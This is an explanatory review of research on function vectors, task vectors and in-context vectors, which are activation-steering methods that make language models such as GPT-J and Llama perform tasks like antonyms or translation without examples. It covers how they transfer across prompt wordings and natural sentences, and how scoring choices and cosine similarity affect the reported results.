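# Function Vectors and In-Context Vectors: Transfer to New Prompts, Composition, and Where They Fail

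## What function vectors, task vectors and in-context vectors are

Function vectors, task vectors and in-context vectors are lists of numbers that researchers take from a language model's internal activity and put back into the same model while it processes a different prompt. Researchers do this to make the model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word or naming a country's capital, without any examples of the task in the prompt. These vectors come from research on in-context learning, in which a model does a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, made this ability famous. Its tests typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy with examples rose faster with model size than accuracy without them.

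A prompt of this kind can be very short:

> hot → cold, big → small, clean →

A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the query. If the examples are pairs of opposites and the query is "clean", a competent model continues with "dirty", although the word "opposite" appears nowhere in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt is the query alone, "clean →". The GPT-3 paper also counted a prompt with a plain-language instruction as zero-shot, but the basic experiments on vectors leave out the instruction as well as the examples. Given only "clean →", a model might reasonably continue with a synonym or a translation, since nothing in the text rules them out.

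So between reading "hot → cold" and producing "dirty", the model must form an internal state that depends on the task. In 2023, two research groups working at the same time each found a way to extract such a state as a single vector and use it in place of the examples.

### One prompt inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in the prompt above "hot" is a token and so is each arrow. At every token position the model keeps a vector. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that both groups used, this vector has 4,096 entries. It passes through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J, and each layer adds something to it:

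h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and h(ℓ−1) is the same vector one layer earlier. m(ℓ) is the output of the layer's feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. a(ℓ,1) to a(ℓ,J) are the outputs of the layer's J attention heads (16 per layer in GPT-J), which move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Each layer adds these outputs to the vector, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a decoder turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the most likely one.

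The final arrow is the most important position here. Its residual stream initially encodes only the arrow token. Any information it later holds about "hot", "cold" or "clean" must have come through attention heads, since no other component moves information between positions. That is why one group copied the arrow's state and the other focused on the heads that write to it.

### Task vectors: copying a whole state

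*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that a model does in-context learning in two stages. Early layers compress the set of examples S into a vector θ, and later layers apply the rule in θ to the query x. This can be written T(S, x) = f(x; A(S)), where T is the whole model, A maps the examples to θ = A(S), and f applies θ to the query. Testing this meant separating the stages, which was difficult because the early layers have access to the query, so θ might contain part of the answer. The later layers also have access to the examples, so they might not need θ.

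This procedure solves both problems. First they ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, big → small, plum →", and saved the state of the last arrow after layer L. That state is the task vector. (Blocking attention to the query, a more obvious fix, worked badly.) Then they started a fresh run on "clean →" with no examples, replaced the arrow's state after layer L with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers. The overwritten token could have been anything, since its own state is discarded. They chose L by trying different layers on a development set, and LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all did best at a similar intermediate layer.

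Across 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the few-shot prompt's accuracy, while the bare query reached only 10–20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a task vector by this comparison. One has formed when inserting it brings accuracy close to that of in-context learning and above the zero-shot level.

Results vary widely around the average. In GPT-J, the few-shot prompt converted capital letters to lowercase without error, while the task vector reached 46% accuracy. In Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open model, accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation fell from 76% with the few-shot prompt to 26% with the task vector. On the antonym task, GPT-J already scored 43% with the bare arrow prompt, so the vector accounts for only 25 points of its 68% score.

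Hendel and colleagues also checked whether the vector still matters when examples are present. They gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The vector mostly overrode the visible examples in each pair, but these are only three pairs.

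### Function vectors: summing the heads that matter

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) started from a similar observation in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They averaged the last-token state over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J during a zero-shot run. The model then gave correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. But a whole state contains much besides the task, and they suspected that a few attention heads supplied the useful part. Their method for finding those heads has five steps.

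1. Run the model on 100 few-shot prompts for a task t, each with ten examples, and use only prompts that the model answers correctly. For each head j in each layer ℓ, average its output at the last token. Call this average ā(ℓ,j,t).
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts for the same task, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". No consistent rule connects the pairs any more, and the probability of "dirty" drops.
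3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with its average from step 1. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer is the head's causal indirect effect.
4. Average that effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all the tasks (18 of them for GPT-J), and rank the heads.
5. Take the set A of top-ranked heads and add up their average outputs for the one task of interest.

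Written out, with p̃ for a shuffled prompt and y for the correct answer, steps 3 and 5 are:

CIE(ℓ,j) = P(y | p̃, with a(ℓ,j) set to ā(ℓ,j,t)) − P(y | p̃)

v(t) = sum of ā(ℓ,j,t) over all heads (ℓ,j) in A

The vector v(t) is the function vector for task t. The set A contains 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from Meta. Ten is a practical choice for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks stops rising much after about ten heads. The ranking averages over tasks, so A is the same for every task in a given model. In GPT-J, the antonym vector and the English–French vector come from the same ten heads and differ only in what those heads output on the two sets of prompts.

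Each head has only a small effect on its own. The strongest one in GPT-J raises the probability of the correct answer by about 0.053 on average, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B by about 0.037. The larger effect comes from their sum, and heads from different layers can be added together because they all write into the same residual stream. Todd and colleagues checked this by adding each head's average back at its own layer instead of adding the sum at one layer. Peak accuracy was about the same for most tasks, somewhat better for past tenses and worse for French.

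To use the vector, they add it to the last token's state at one layer, about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole state, as in the first experiment, raised it to only 9.5%, so selecting specific heads clearly helps. These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they are best read as the share of its few-shot ability that the vector restores. Including the other queries changed the results little.

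At the final token, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "small" in the prompt above). This resembles the behavior of an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. But only three of the ten GPT-J heads also behave like induction heads on random repeated text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise treats the two types of head as distinct but correlated mechanisms. Ranking heads by causal effect requires a long search with known answers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead picks heads by how far their outputs deviate from a prediction of their average behavior. Between seven and ten of the ten heads it picked stayed the same when the example pairs changed.

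In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a function vector for each individual prompt. They then masked attention so that the last token could attend only to one example and the query, which gave a vector for each example. The vector for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum of these one-example vectors, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). In the sample prompt, "hot → cold" and "big → small" would each contribute an antonym vector. The weights depend on attention, and examples that fit only one task get more attention than examples that would fit several.

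A head's output on a few-shot prompt also has a part that has nothing to do with the examples. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split it exactly:

u = w·u′ + b

Here u is the head's output, and u′ is what the output would have been with the examples masked. The number w, between 0 and 1, is the share of attention left for tokens outside the examples, and b is what the head picks up from the examples. The examples therefore add b to the output and multiply u′ by w, which shrinks it. A function vector can capture the average of b plus the average of w·u′ over many queries. It cannot reproduce the shrinking, because u′ changes with every new query.

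### Replacing a state and adding to it

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, put both insertions into one formula:

h ← α·h + λ·v

Here h is the state at the chosen layer and v is the vector. With α = 0 and λ = 1, the vector replaces the state, as in the task-vector recipe. With α = 1, the vector is added to the state, as in the function-vector recipe. The two settings test different things.

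Replacement erases everything the model had computed from the new prompt at that position. With "clean →" this loses almost nothing, because the arrow's state held little useful information and later layers can still fetch "clean" from its own position by attention. A success shows that the copied state and the query together are enough for the task. It is weaker evidence about which part of the copied state mattered, since a whole state also includes the format of the prompt it came from and traces of the dummy query.

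Addition keeps the new prompt's state in place, so the vector has to outweigh whatever output that state already favors. The vector's size therefore matters as well as its direction, so Wang and colleagues try a range of multipliers and layers and report the best. Addition also suits running text, because the state at the last position of an unfinished sentence carries grammar and subject matter that the continuation needs, and overwriting the state would discard them. Todd and colleagues added their antonym vector to ordinary English sentences and still got antonyms.

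We cannot tell from the published accuracies which method is stronger, because they come from prompt formats with different baselines. For antonyms in GPT-J, replacement gave 68% on arrow prompts, where the model scored 43% unaided. Addition gave 48.2% on a question-and-answer layout, where the model's unaided accuracy was far lower.

An in-context vector is a direction computed from activation differences between paired texts, such as toxic and polite versions of a sentence, and added at every layer with an adjustable strength. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) groups it with function vectors as work concurrent with task vectors. All three methods change a model's activations while it runs and leave its weights unchanged. "Task vector" also has an older, different meaning from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), where it is a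 fine-tuned model's weights minus its weights before fine-tuning.

### A trigger that need not contain the answer

For some tasks, a function vector looks a little like a set of likely answers. The decoder that turns a model's final state into word probabilities can be applied to any vector of the right length, including a function vector. When Todd and colleagues did this, the top words for country–capital were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and singular–plural gave plural nouns. The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but would answer few antonym prompts. English–French gave gibberish. Hendel and colleagues saw something similar in their task vectors. French-to-English gave words such as "English" and "translate" in LLaMA 13B, but mostly filler such as "in", "and" and "the" in Pythia 12B.

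Todd and colleagues tested whether the tokens a function vector decodes to explain its effect. They took the 100 most probable tokens and optimized a new vector to decode to the same probabilities over them. The match was nearly perfect. They then inserted the new vector into GPT-J in place of the original, and repeated the test with a vector fitted to the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

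| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country–capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English–French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present–past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular–plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The 100-token substitute is close to useless for four of the six tasks. The exceptions are country–capital and singular–plural, which keeps about half its accuracy, so a list of promising words seems to be part of the mechanism for these two. The results in the last column are harder to interpret. A vector of 4,096 numbers fitted to reproduce 50,000 probabilities has little freedom left, so a good fit may land near the original vector. The recovery on antonyms and French is therefore weak evidence that vocabulary explains the effect. The 100-token version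 is a better test because it leaves most of the vector undetermined.

Simple algebra also shows that the antonym vector can't work by adding a fixed offset to a word's representation. If it did, big + v = small and, because antonyms run both ways, small + v = big. Together these give 2v = 0, so v = 0 and big and small would have the same representation. Yet one fixed function vector produces antonyms in both directions. The same argument applies to any cyclic task. With a "next item" vector, for example, GPT-J answered "Sunday" with "Monday" and "z" with "a".

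The vector instead triggers computation in later layers. It works when added in the lower or middle layers, but has almost no effect when added beyond roughly two thirds of the network's depth. If it simply made certain words more likely, it should work at least as well near the output, where no later layer can disturb it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found vectors that do work in this simpler way. They took the output of one late feed-forward network in GPT2-Medium, the update that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and inserted it where the model was about to repeat "China". The top prediction became "Beijing". Across all the countries they tested, the correct capital ranked first 21.3% of the time. These vectors act in the last quarter of the network, where function vectors no longer work.

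The words a function vector promotes depend on the query. Given "South Africa", the country–capital vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the first piece of "Pretoria", by 4.7, which is about a hundredfold increase in probability. The log-probability of "London", which ranks high when one decodes the vector directly, rose by only 1.3. Given "Syria", the same vector promoted "Damascus" most. The difference must therefore come from the query and from what the model's later layers do with it.

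Because of this division of labor, a vector might work outside the prompts it came from, but only if the later layers can find a usable query in the new prompt. How much can the prompt's wording, answer format or language change before the vector stops triggering its task? Can adding the vectors for two simple tasks produce a vector for the compound task? Which tasks can a model do from examples but not, so far, from any single vector?

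## Using an antonym vector in ordinary sentences

On the project page for their 2023 paper, Todd and colleagues call function vectors "surprisingly robust" to new contexts, "including natural text". To test how well a vector still causes its task in prompts unlike those that produced it, they extracted every vector from the same kind of few-shot prompt, with ten examples laid out as questions and answers. They then added the vectors to prompts that looked less and less like the source. Some had scrambled examples or none, and others used different labels and punctuation. The last were plain English sentences, which are a harder test because an ordinary sentence already has a likely continuation of its own.

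### Scrambled examples and no examples

The prompts most similar to the original ones keep the same layout. In the zero-shot version, GPT-J receives "Q: clean" on one line and "A:" on the next, and should produce "dirty". Without a vector, it often repeats the query, answering "Sunday" with "Sunday". The shuffled-label version adds ten examples with scrambled answers, like the prompts used to rank the heads. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, French, past tenses and plurals. GPT-NeoX is an open model with 20 billion parameters.

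| Model | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

In GPT-J the vector adds about 52 points in both settings, though from very different starting points. The 90.8% on shuffled prompts is weaker evidence of portability than the 57.5% on zero-shot prompts, because shuffled prompts are the easier test. A shuffled prompt still shows the layout and a sample of plausible answers, so only the rule is missing, and Todd and colleagues note that a model can infer some tasks even from wrong labels. Even the cruder vector, the average of the whole state, reached 79.5% on shuffled prompts, compared with only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts.

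The zero-shot average does not show how widely results differ between tasks such as country–capital and present–past. In GPT-J, the standard deviation across tasks is 27.6 points, while repeated runs on any one of the six tasks vary by only 1 to 6 points. The larger Llama 2 70B has a higher average, but its standard deviation is still 27.7 points and its French score is still low.

On 34 further tasks, the vectors brought GPT-J to 46.1% accuracy zero-shot and 80.4% with shuffled labels. Llama 2 70B reached 74.2% and 93.5%. Many of these tasks only require the model to pick something out of the prompt, such as the one fruit in a list of animals. Four vectors had very little effect in GPT-J: those for lowercasing a first letter, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym and labeling the sentiment of a movie review. The sentiment result is odd because that vector decodes to "positive" and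 "negative", the two labels the task needs. Todd and colleagues left out tasks on which GPT-J, even with examples, did poorly compared with always guessing the most common answer, so the averages describe tasks that the model can already learn from examples in a prompt.

### Twenty other layouts

All of these prompts use the same "Q:" and "A:" format as the source prompts, and a vector might depend on that format. To test this, Todd and colleagues wrote 20 other templates, with different prefixes and different separators between the parts of each pair, and added the original vectors to GPT-J on prompts in these templates. Average accuracy over the six tasks rose from 6.2% to 40.0% (standard deviation 16.7 points) on zero-shot prompts, and from 32.3% to 76.2% (standard deviation 13.8 points) on prompts with shuffled labels.

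The paper describes these results as similar to those with the original template, which somewhat overstates the similarity. Changing only the template's labels and punctuation reduces the vector's gain on zero-shot prompts from 52 points to 34, a loss of about a third. On prompts with shuffled labels, the gain falls from 52 points to 44. This loss may be smaller because the shuffled examples help the model adapt to the new layout, which a zero-shot prompt shows only in part.

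The spread matters as much as the drop. With a mean of 40.0% and a standard deviation of 16.7, results of 25% or 55% are unremarkable. The pooled figures also don't separate tasks that are hard in any layout from layouts that may suit a vector badly. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular vector will still work after a particular rewording. The experiment shows that the vectors don't depend entirely on the letters "Q" and "A", but not that they work about equally well everywhere. Later experiments test this by moving vectors between individual wordings.

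### Five English sentences

For the natural-text test, Todd and colleagues put a query word into a sentence and had GPT-J generate five more tokens. They added the vector at layer 9, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. A completion passed if the listed answer appeared anywhere in the five tokens. The table shows the share of completions that passed with the vector added.

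| Sentence | Antonym | Capitalize | English–French | Present–past | Singular–plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 82.9% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7% | 84.5% | 41.7% | 67.2% | 72.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1% | 76.1% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 36.0% |
| While reading a book, I came across the word "x". […] it turns out that it means | 46.0% | 97.8% | 45.6% | 55.8% | 81.1% |
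| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7% | 81.5% | 44.2% | 57.2% | 77.0% |

Without the vector, GPT-J gave the listed antonym between 0.0% and 2.7% of the time. Its scores without a vector were at most 0.7% for French, past tenses and plurals, and 3.7% to 12.5% for capitalization.

The antonym completions read quite naturally. GPT-J on its own explains "limitless" as "without limits", but with the vector it gives "finite". When a sentence describes looking up "marriage" in a dictionary, GPT-J alone begins a legal definition, but with the vector it writes "divorce". Given "When I think of sit, I usually", the model with the vector writes "think of stand". The antonym comes third, after the verb that the grammar requires, so the vector does more than force an antonym into the next position.

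The last sentence in the table is the strongest test because it ends in "a synonym for", which clearly specifies the task. GPT-J alone completes it correctly, with "harm" for "injure" and "wrong" for "erroneous". With the vector, it writes "heal" and "correct", and it gives the listed antonym 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the vector. Here the vector makes the model do the opposite of what the prompt specifies, so it can't merely be settling an ambiguous prompt, as it might be on a bare query.

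Two details slightly weaken the result. Its standard deviation over repeated runs is 11.0 points, more than twice that of any other antonym sentence, and the score doesn't show what the model wrote in the other 47% of cases, which could be synonyms, unlisted antonyms or something unrelated. The vector's strong effect also has a drawback, since the completed sentence now states that "erroneous" is a synonym for "correct".

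"When I think of x, I usually" is the worst sentence for every task in the table except antonyms. Grammar may explain part of this, because a verb has to follow "usually" and the model may use up its five tokens before it gives the answer. But the antonym vector reaches 61.1% with the same grammar. Perhaps this is because people readily associate words with their opposites, so "think of stand" is a sensible continuation when x is "sit". Continuing with "think of dogs" when x is "dog" would be odd.

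Country–capital needed sentences of its own, and Todd and colleagues allowed ten tokens instead of five:

| Sentence | GPT-J | With vector |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of years ago I visited x, and | 3.9% | 56.7% |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| When you think of x, | 7.4% | 72.4% |

The middle sentence has a much higher baseline because a capital is a reasonable thing to recommend to a traveler. With the vector, the model again fits its answer to the sentence. After the visit to Belarus it continues "I was in Minsk", and for Egypt it mentions Cairo along with the pyramids and the Nile. The text after the capital is weaker. One completion calls Rome the largest city in the world, and another repeats that Castries, the capital of Saint Lucia, is a very beautiful city. The scoring doesn't count such errors, and GPT-J can make them without any vector, so it's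 hard to tell how much the vector contributes to them.

### The French vector changes more than one word

The English–French vector comes from prompts that pair single English words with single French ones and contain no French sentences. Yet when GPT-J is given this vector and the prompt "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for", it writes "lien" and then translates the prompt's sentence into French as "et le mot 'lien' peut être compris comme un synonyme". After translating "knight" as "chevalier", it starts a new French paragraph that is about reading a book and contains a misplaced accent.

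GPT-J normally completes "The word "daily" means" with "every day", but with the vector added it writes "tous les jours", which is French for "every day". The model seems to have kept its definition and changed the language, since a plain word lookup would more likely have produced "quotidien". Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector captured more than the original task. It may combine an instruction to translate the query with a more general tendency to write French.

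The effect isn't consistent. After "lecteurs", the translation of "readers", the text returns to English. The English–Spanish vector sometimes produces a mixture, such as "I usually pense sobre zapatos" for "shoes". Part of the spillover may come from the procedure, because the model receives the French vector again at every new token. Once the text contains a few French words, more French becomes likely even without the repeated vector. Adding the vector only once, at the last token of the prompt, would help separate these causes.

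In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in three small multilingual models. Each vector also raised correct translations into other languages in the model's ranking of next words. Much of a French translation vector may therefore encode translation in general, with the target language as a weaker or separate component. They also describe work by Lasnier and colleagues (2026), who found that separate small sets of attention heads identify the target language and carry over the meaning of a sentence. A function vector adds the outputs of its heads together, so it could easily contain both. GPT-J is an older and mostly English model, though, and its French vector did produce French.

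### What the scoring rules do to the numbers

Three choices in these experiments affect how strong the claim looks. The first is the filter that leaves out queries the model gets wrong even with ten examples, which makes the scores higher than accuracy on the whole task would be. If the model answers 80% of the queries correctly with ten examples and the vector restores 57.5% of those, accuracy over all queries is 0.8 × 57.5% = 46%, plus whatever the vector achieves on the rest. The filter is reasonable for testing portability, since a vector can't be expected to transfer an ability the model lacks, and removing the filter changed the results little.

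The second choice is to accept a match anywhere in five tokens. On zero-shot prompts, only the first token counts, and it has to be the model's top prediction. The looser rule is necessary in sentences because an article, a quotation mark or "think of" may come before the antonym, but it gives the model several chances to produce a match. It could even count "not small" as an antonym of "big". Without the vector, GPT-J produces almost no antonyms under the same rule, so the rule may inflate a score of 55% but can't produce the gap between 55% and 1.5%.

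The third is that the vector is added at each of the first five tokens, so a model that misses on the first token has further chances to produce the answer. This very likely raises the scores, and it means that a high score doesn't show that a single addition is enough to start and complete the task. On zero-shot prompts, one addition has to produce the answer immediately.

Because of these differences, Todd and colleagues' conclusion that the vectors do about as well in natural text as on zero-shot prompts doesn't hold up well. The averages over the sentences are higher for four of the six tasks. Past tenses go from 19.7% on zero-shot prompts to 49% in sentences, and plurals from 47.0% to 70%. It would be strange if a vector from a question-and-answer layout worked better in a sentence about a dictionary than in its own layout. The extra tokens and extra additions of the vector are a more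 likely reason, although the sentences may also help by leading up to a single word. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, used the same sentence templates with Llama 2-Chat 7B. Accuracy dropped in natural text even though they accepted a match anywhere in the output, but it stayed well above the baseline.

Other choices lower the scores. The antonym data originally listed several answers for some words, such as both "difficult" and "complex" for "simple", but Todd and colleagues kept only one for each, so a model that writes the other is marked wrong. The same happens in French, where the listed translation of "advertisement" is "publicité" but the vector also promotes the first pieces of "annonce", which is just as correct. Todd and colleagues also used layer 9 of GPT-J for every sentence and task, without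 searching for the best layer in each case.

None of this comes close to accounting for the main result. An antonym vector from a list of word pairs makes GPT-J write antonyms in all five sentences, usually more than half the time, where it otherwise almost never does. The experiment doesn't show how much this depends on the sentences, which are all short, end soon after the query word and leave room for a single-word answer. Every vector also came from one layout, so the tests can't show whether another layout would have produced the same vector. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, report that it often wouldn't, since function vectors from open-ended prompts are nearly orthogonal to those for the same concept from multiple-choice prompts.

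## Moving a vector between eight wordings of the same task

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tests which rewordings of a task a vector still works on. For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf wrote eight prompts, extracted a vector from each and tried it on the other seven. The prompts come in four styles, with two wordings in each. For antonyms, one of the natural prompts is "The opposite of X is", while a symbolic one is written "antonym(X) =". The question style asks for the antonym of X directly, and a formal prompt reads "Antonym relation: X maps to".

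Moving a vector from wording A to wording B is a different test from moving one from B to A, so eight wordings give 8 × 7 = 56 directed pairs per task. That makes 672 pairs per model and 4,032 across six models, which are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

### Subtracting the prompt without examples

Nadaf calls the vectors function vectors, but they are mean-difference vectors. For one task, one wording and one layer, the formula is:

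v = mean of h(few-shot) − mean of h(zero-shot)

Here h is the residual stream at the last token, and each mean covers the same 15 queries. The few-shot prompts put five worked examples in the chosen wording before the query, and the zero-shot prompts contain only the query. In one passage, the paper describes the zero-shot prompts as having incorrect examples, but the appendix that specifies the prompts uses queries alone. Steering adds α·v to h in a new prompt, where α sets the strength.

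A mean-difference vector contains everything that changes, on average, when five examples come before the query. That includes the task, but it can also include a general tendency to give a short answer immediately. Todd and colleagues' function vectors instead sum the outputs of a few selected heads. A mean-difference vector takes much less compute because it doesn't require a search for the important heads.

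With α = 1, the steered state equals mean few-shot state + (h − mean zero-shot state). The term in parentheses is the difference between the new prompt's state and the average zero-shot state. It includes the effects of the query word and any change in wording, and steering preserves it. The vector should therefore transfer if five examples shift the model's state in roughly the same way under both wordings.

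### Accuracy on the other seven wordings

The table shows results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. An answer counts as correct if it appears within the first five generated tokens, or the first three in the first-letter task. "Uppercase" means capitalizing the whole word, whereas Todd and colleagues' capitalization task changed only the first letter.

| Task | No vector | Five examples | Vector, same wording | Vector, other wordings |
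|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 76% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonym | 20% | 58% | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Country–capital | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English–Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Object–color | 3% | 49% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 45% | 88% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Uppercase | 7% | 86% | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter | 17% | 26% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

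Changing the wording lowers accuracy only slightly on most of these tasks. Accuracy on antonyms, colors and plurals is slightly higher on other wordings, but differences of about a point mean nothing when each test uses only 50 queries. Gemma's accuracy on plurals is above 99% with or without a change of wording.

The English–Spanish vector transfers less well than its accuracy suggests, because Llama already gets 56% without a vector (first column). The vector adds 27 points on its own wording but only about 10 on the others, losing nearly two thirds of its effect. The past-tense vector keeps about three quarters of its gain, and the country–capital vector keeps nearly all of it. Nadaf attributes the Spanish drop to a few source wordings that produce weak vectors. The vector from "translate_es(X) =" reaches only 56% even on its own wording, compared with 94% for the vector from "The Spanish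 word for X is".

Whether the two wordings shared a style made no measurable difference. In base Llama, vectors reached 42.4% on average when moved within a style and 43.8% when moved to a different one. The other five models gave similarly close results, and the p-value was above 0.30 in all six. The comparison is not very sensitive, because only 8 of the 56 pairs for each task stay within a style and the test mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Still, if the vectors mostly carried punctuation and phrasing, staying within a style would probably have given a clear advantage in at least one model.

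How well a vector works on the wording it came from is a better predictor of transfer accuracy, with correlations of r = 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. Nadaf concludes that failed transfer is mainly a problem of weak source vectors, and recommends testing a vector on its own wording first. That advice is sensible, but the correlation pools all tasks. Plural vectors do well everywhere and synonym vectors do poorly everywhere, which would produce a high correlation even if source quality did not predict transfer among the eight wordings of a single task.

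The plural results also show that a low score on the source wording doesn't always mean a weak vector. "X in plural form is" reaches 16% with its own vector, while six of the other wordings reach 100% with theirs. The overall transfer score is 88.7%, so even if all 42 pairs without this wording scored 100%, the 14 pairs that include it would have to average about 55%. Either its vector works much better on other wordings, or vectors from other wordings work much better on it.

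Rewording did more harm in later work on a different kind of intervention. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) moved representations between prompts with paraphrased descriptions. Most interventions still succeeded, but the success rate dropped noticeably. Averaging seemed to reduce the drop, perhaps because it cancels out the phrasing of individual prompts. Nadaf's vectors are averaged over queries but not over wordings, so averaging over several wordings might improve transfer.

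### Why the angle between two vectors predicts little

If two wordings produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction, one might expect the vectors to be interchangeable. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Nadaf added it to a regression that already used the task to predict transfer accuracy. In base Llama, the task alone explained 40.2% of the variance, and adding the cosine raised this to 41.0%. The largest improvement in any model was 1.1 percentage points.

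Cosine similarity can be a poor guide to whether two vectors have the same effect if only part of each vector affects the answer. Suppose two vectors share a useful part of length 1, but each also has an irrelevant part of length 3, at right angles to the useful part and to the other irrelevant part. Their cosine is 1/10, although they have the same effect. If they instead share the irrelevant part and have different useful parts of length 1, again at right angles, their cosine is 9/10, although only one of them may make the model perform the task.

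Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) gave a general form of this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small interventions, the change in the model's output scores is approximately α·J·v, where the matrix J describes how each output score responds to each entry of the state. If J·n = 0 for some vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect under this approximation, however large the angle between them. But J changes with the prompt, so a part of the vector that has no effect in one wording could matter in another.

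They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. For sentiment, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the difference would also be small if neither vector changed the sentiment much.

Other steering experiments show the same mismatch between how well vectors align and how well they work. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet many of them tended to work on the same datasets. They agreed much less on individual examples, where one vector sometimes helped and another failed. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a vector in Gemma-3 12B that transferred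 across datasets without aligning with the other vectors, while vectors in Qwen-3.5 9B aligned moderately but had no effect. So the near-orthogonal vectors that Opielka and colleagues found for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts don't by themselves prove that transfer between those formats fails.

Nadaf's summary that the angle between two vectors gives no information about transfer once the task is known is slightly overstated. The regression fits one slope for all tasks, so relationships in opposite directions can cancel. Cosine and transfer correlate at +0.589 within the color task in instruction-tuned Mistral, but at −0.461 for naming categories in base Mistral. The analysis also counts each pair once at every layer tested, which is 16 layers in Llama. Two vectors can be closely aligned at a late layer and still fail there because too few layers remain to carry out the task. Cosine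 is a poor predictor because nobody knows in advance which tasks it will work for, or whether the relationship will be positive or negative.

In an earlier, smaller study, Nadaf tested antonyms, uppercase and sentiment reversal in Llama-3.1-8B. Even on their own wordings, the base model's vectors reached only 0.0% for uppercase and 2.1% for sentiment reversal, compared with 57.3% for antonyms. The vectors for the two failing tasks happened to have high cosines across wordings, while the antonym vectors had lower ones. This difference between tasks could explain why the study found a correlation of −0.572 between alignment and transfer over 2,688 combinations of wording pair and layer, which seemed to show that better-aligned vectors transfer worse.

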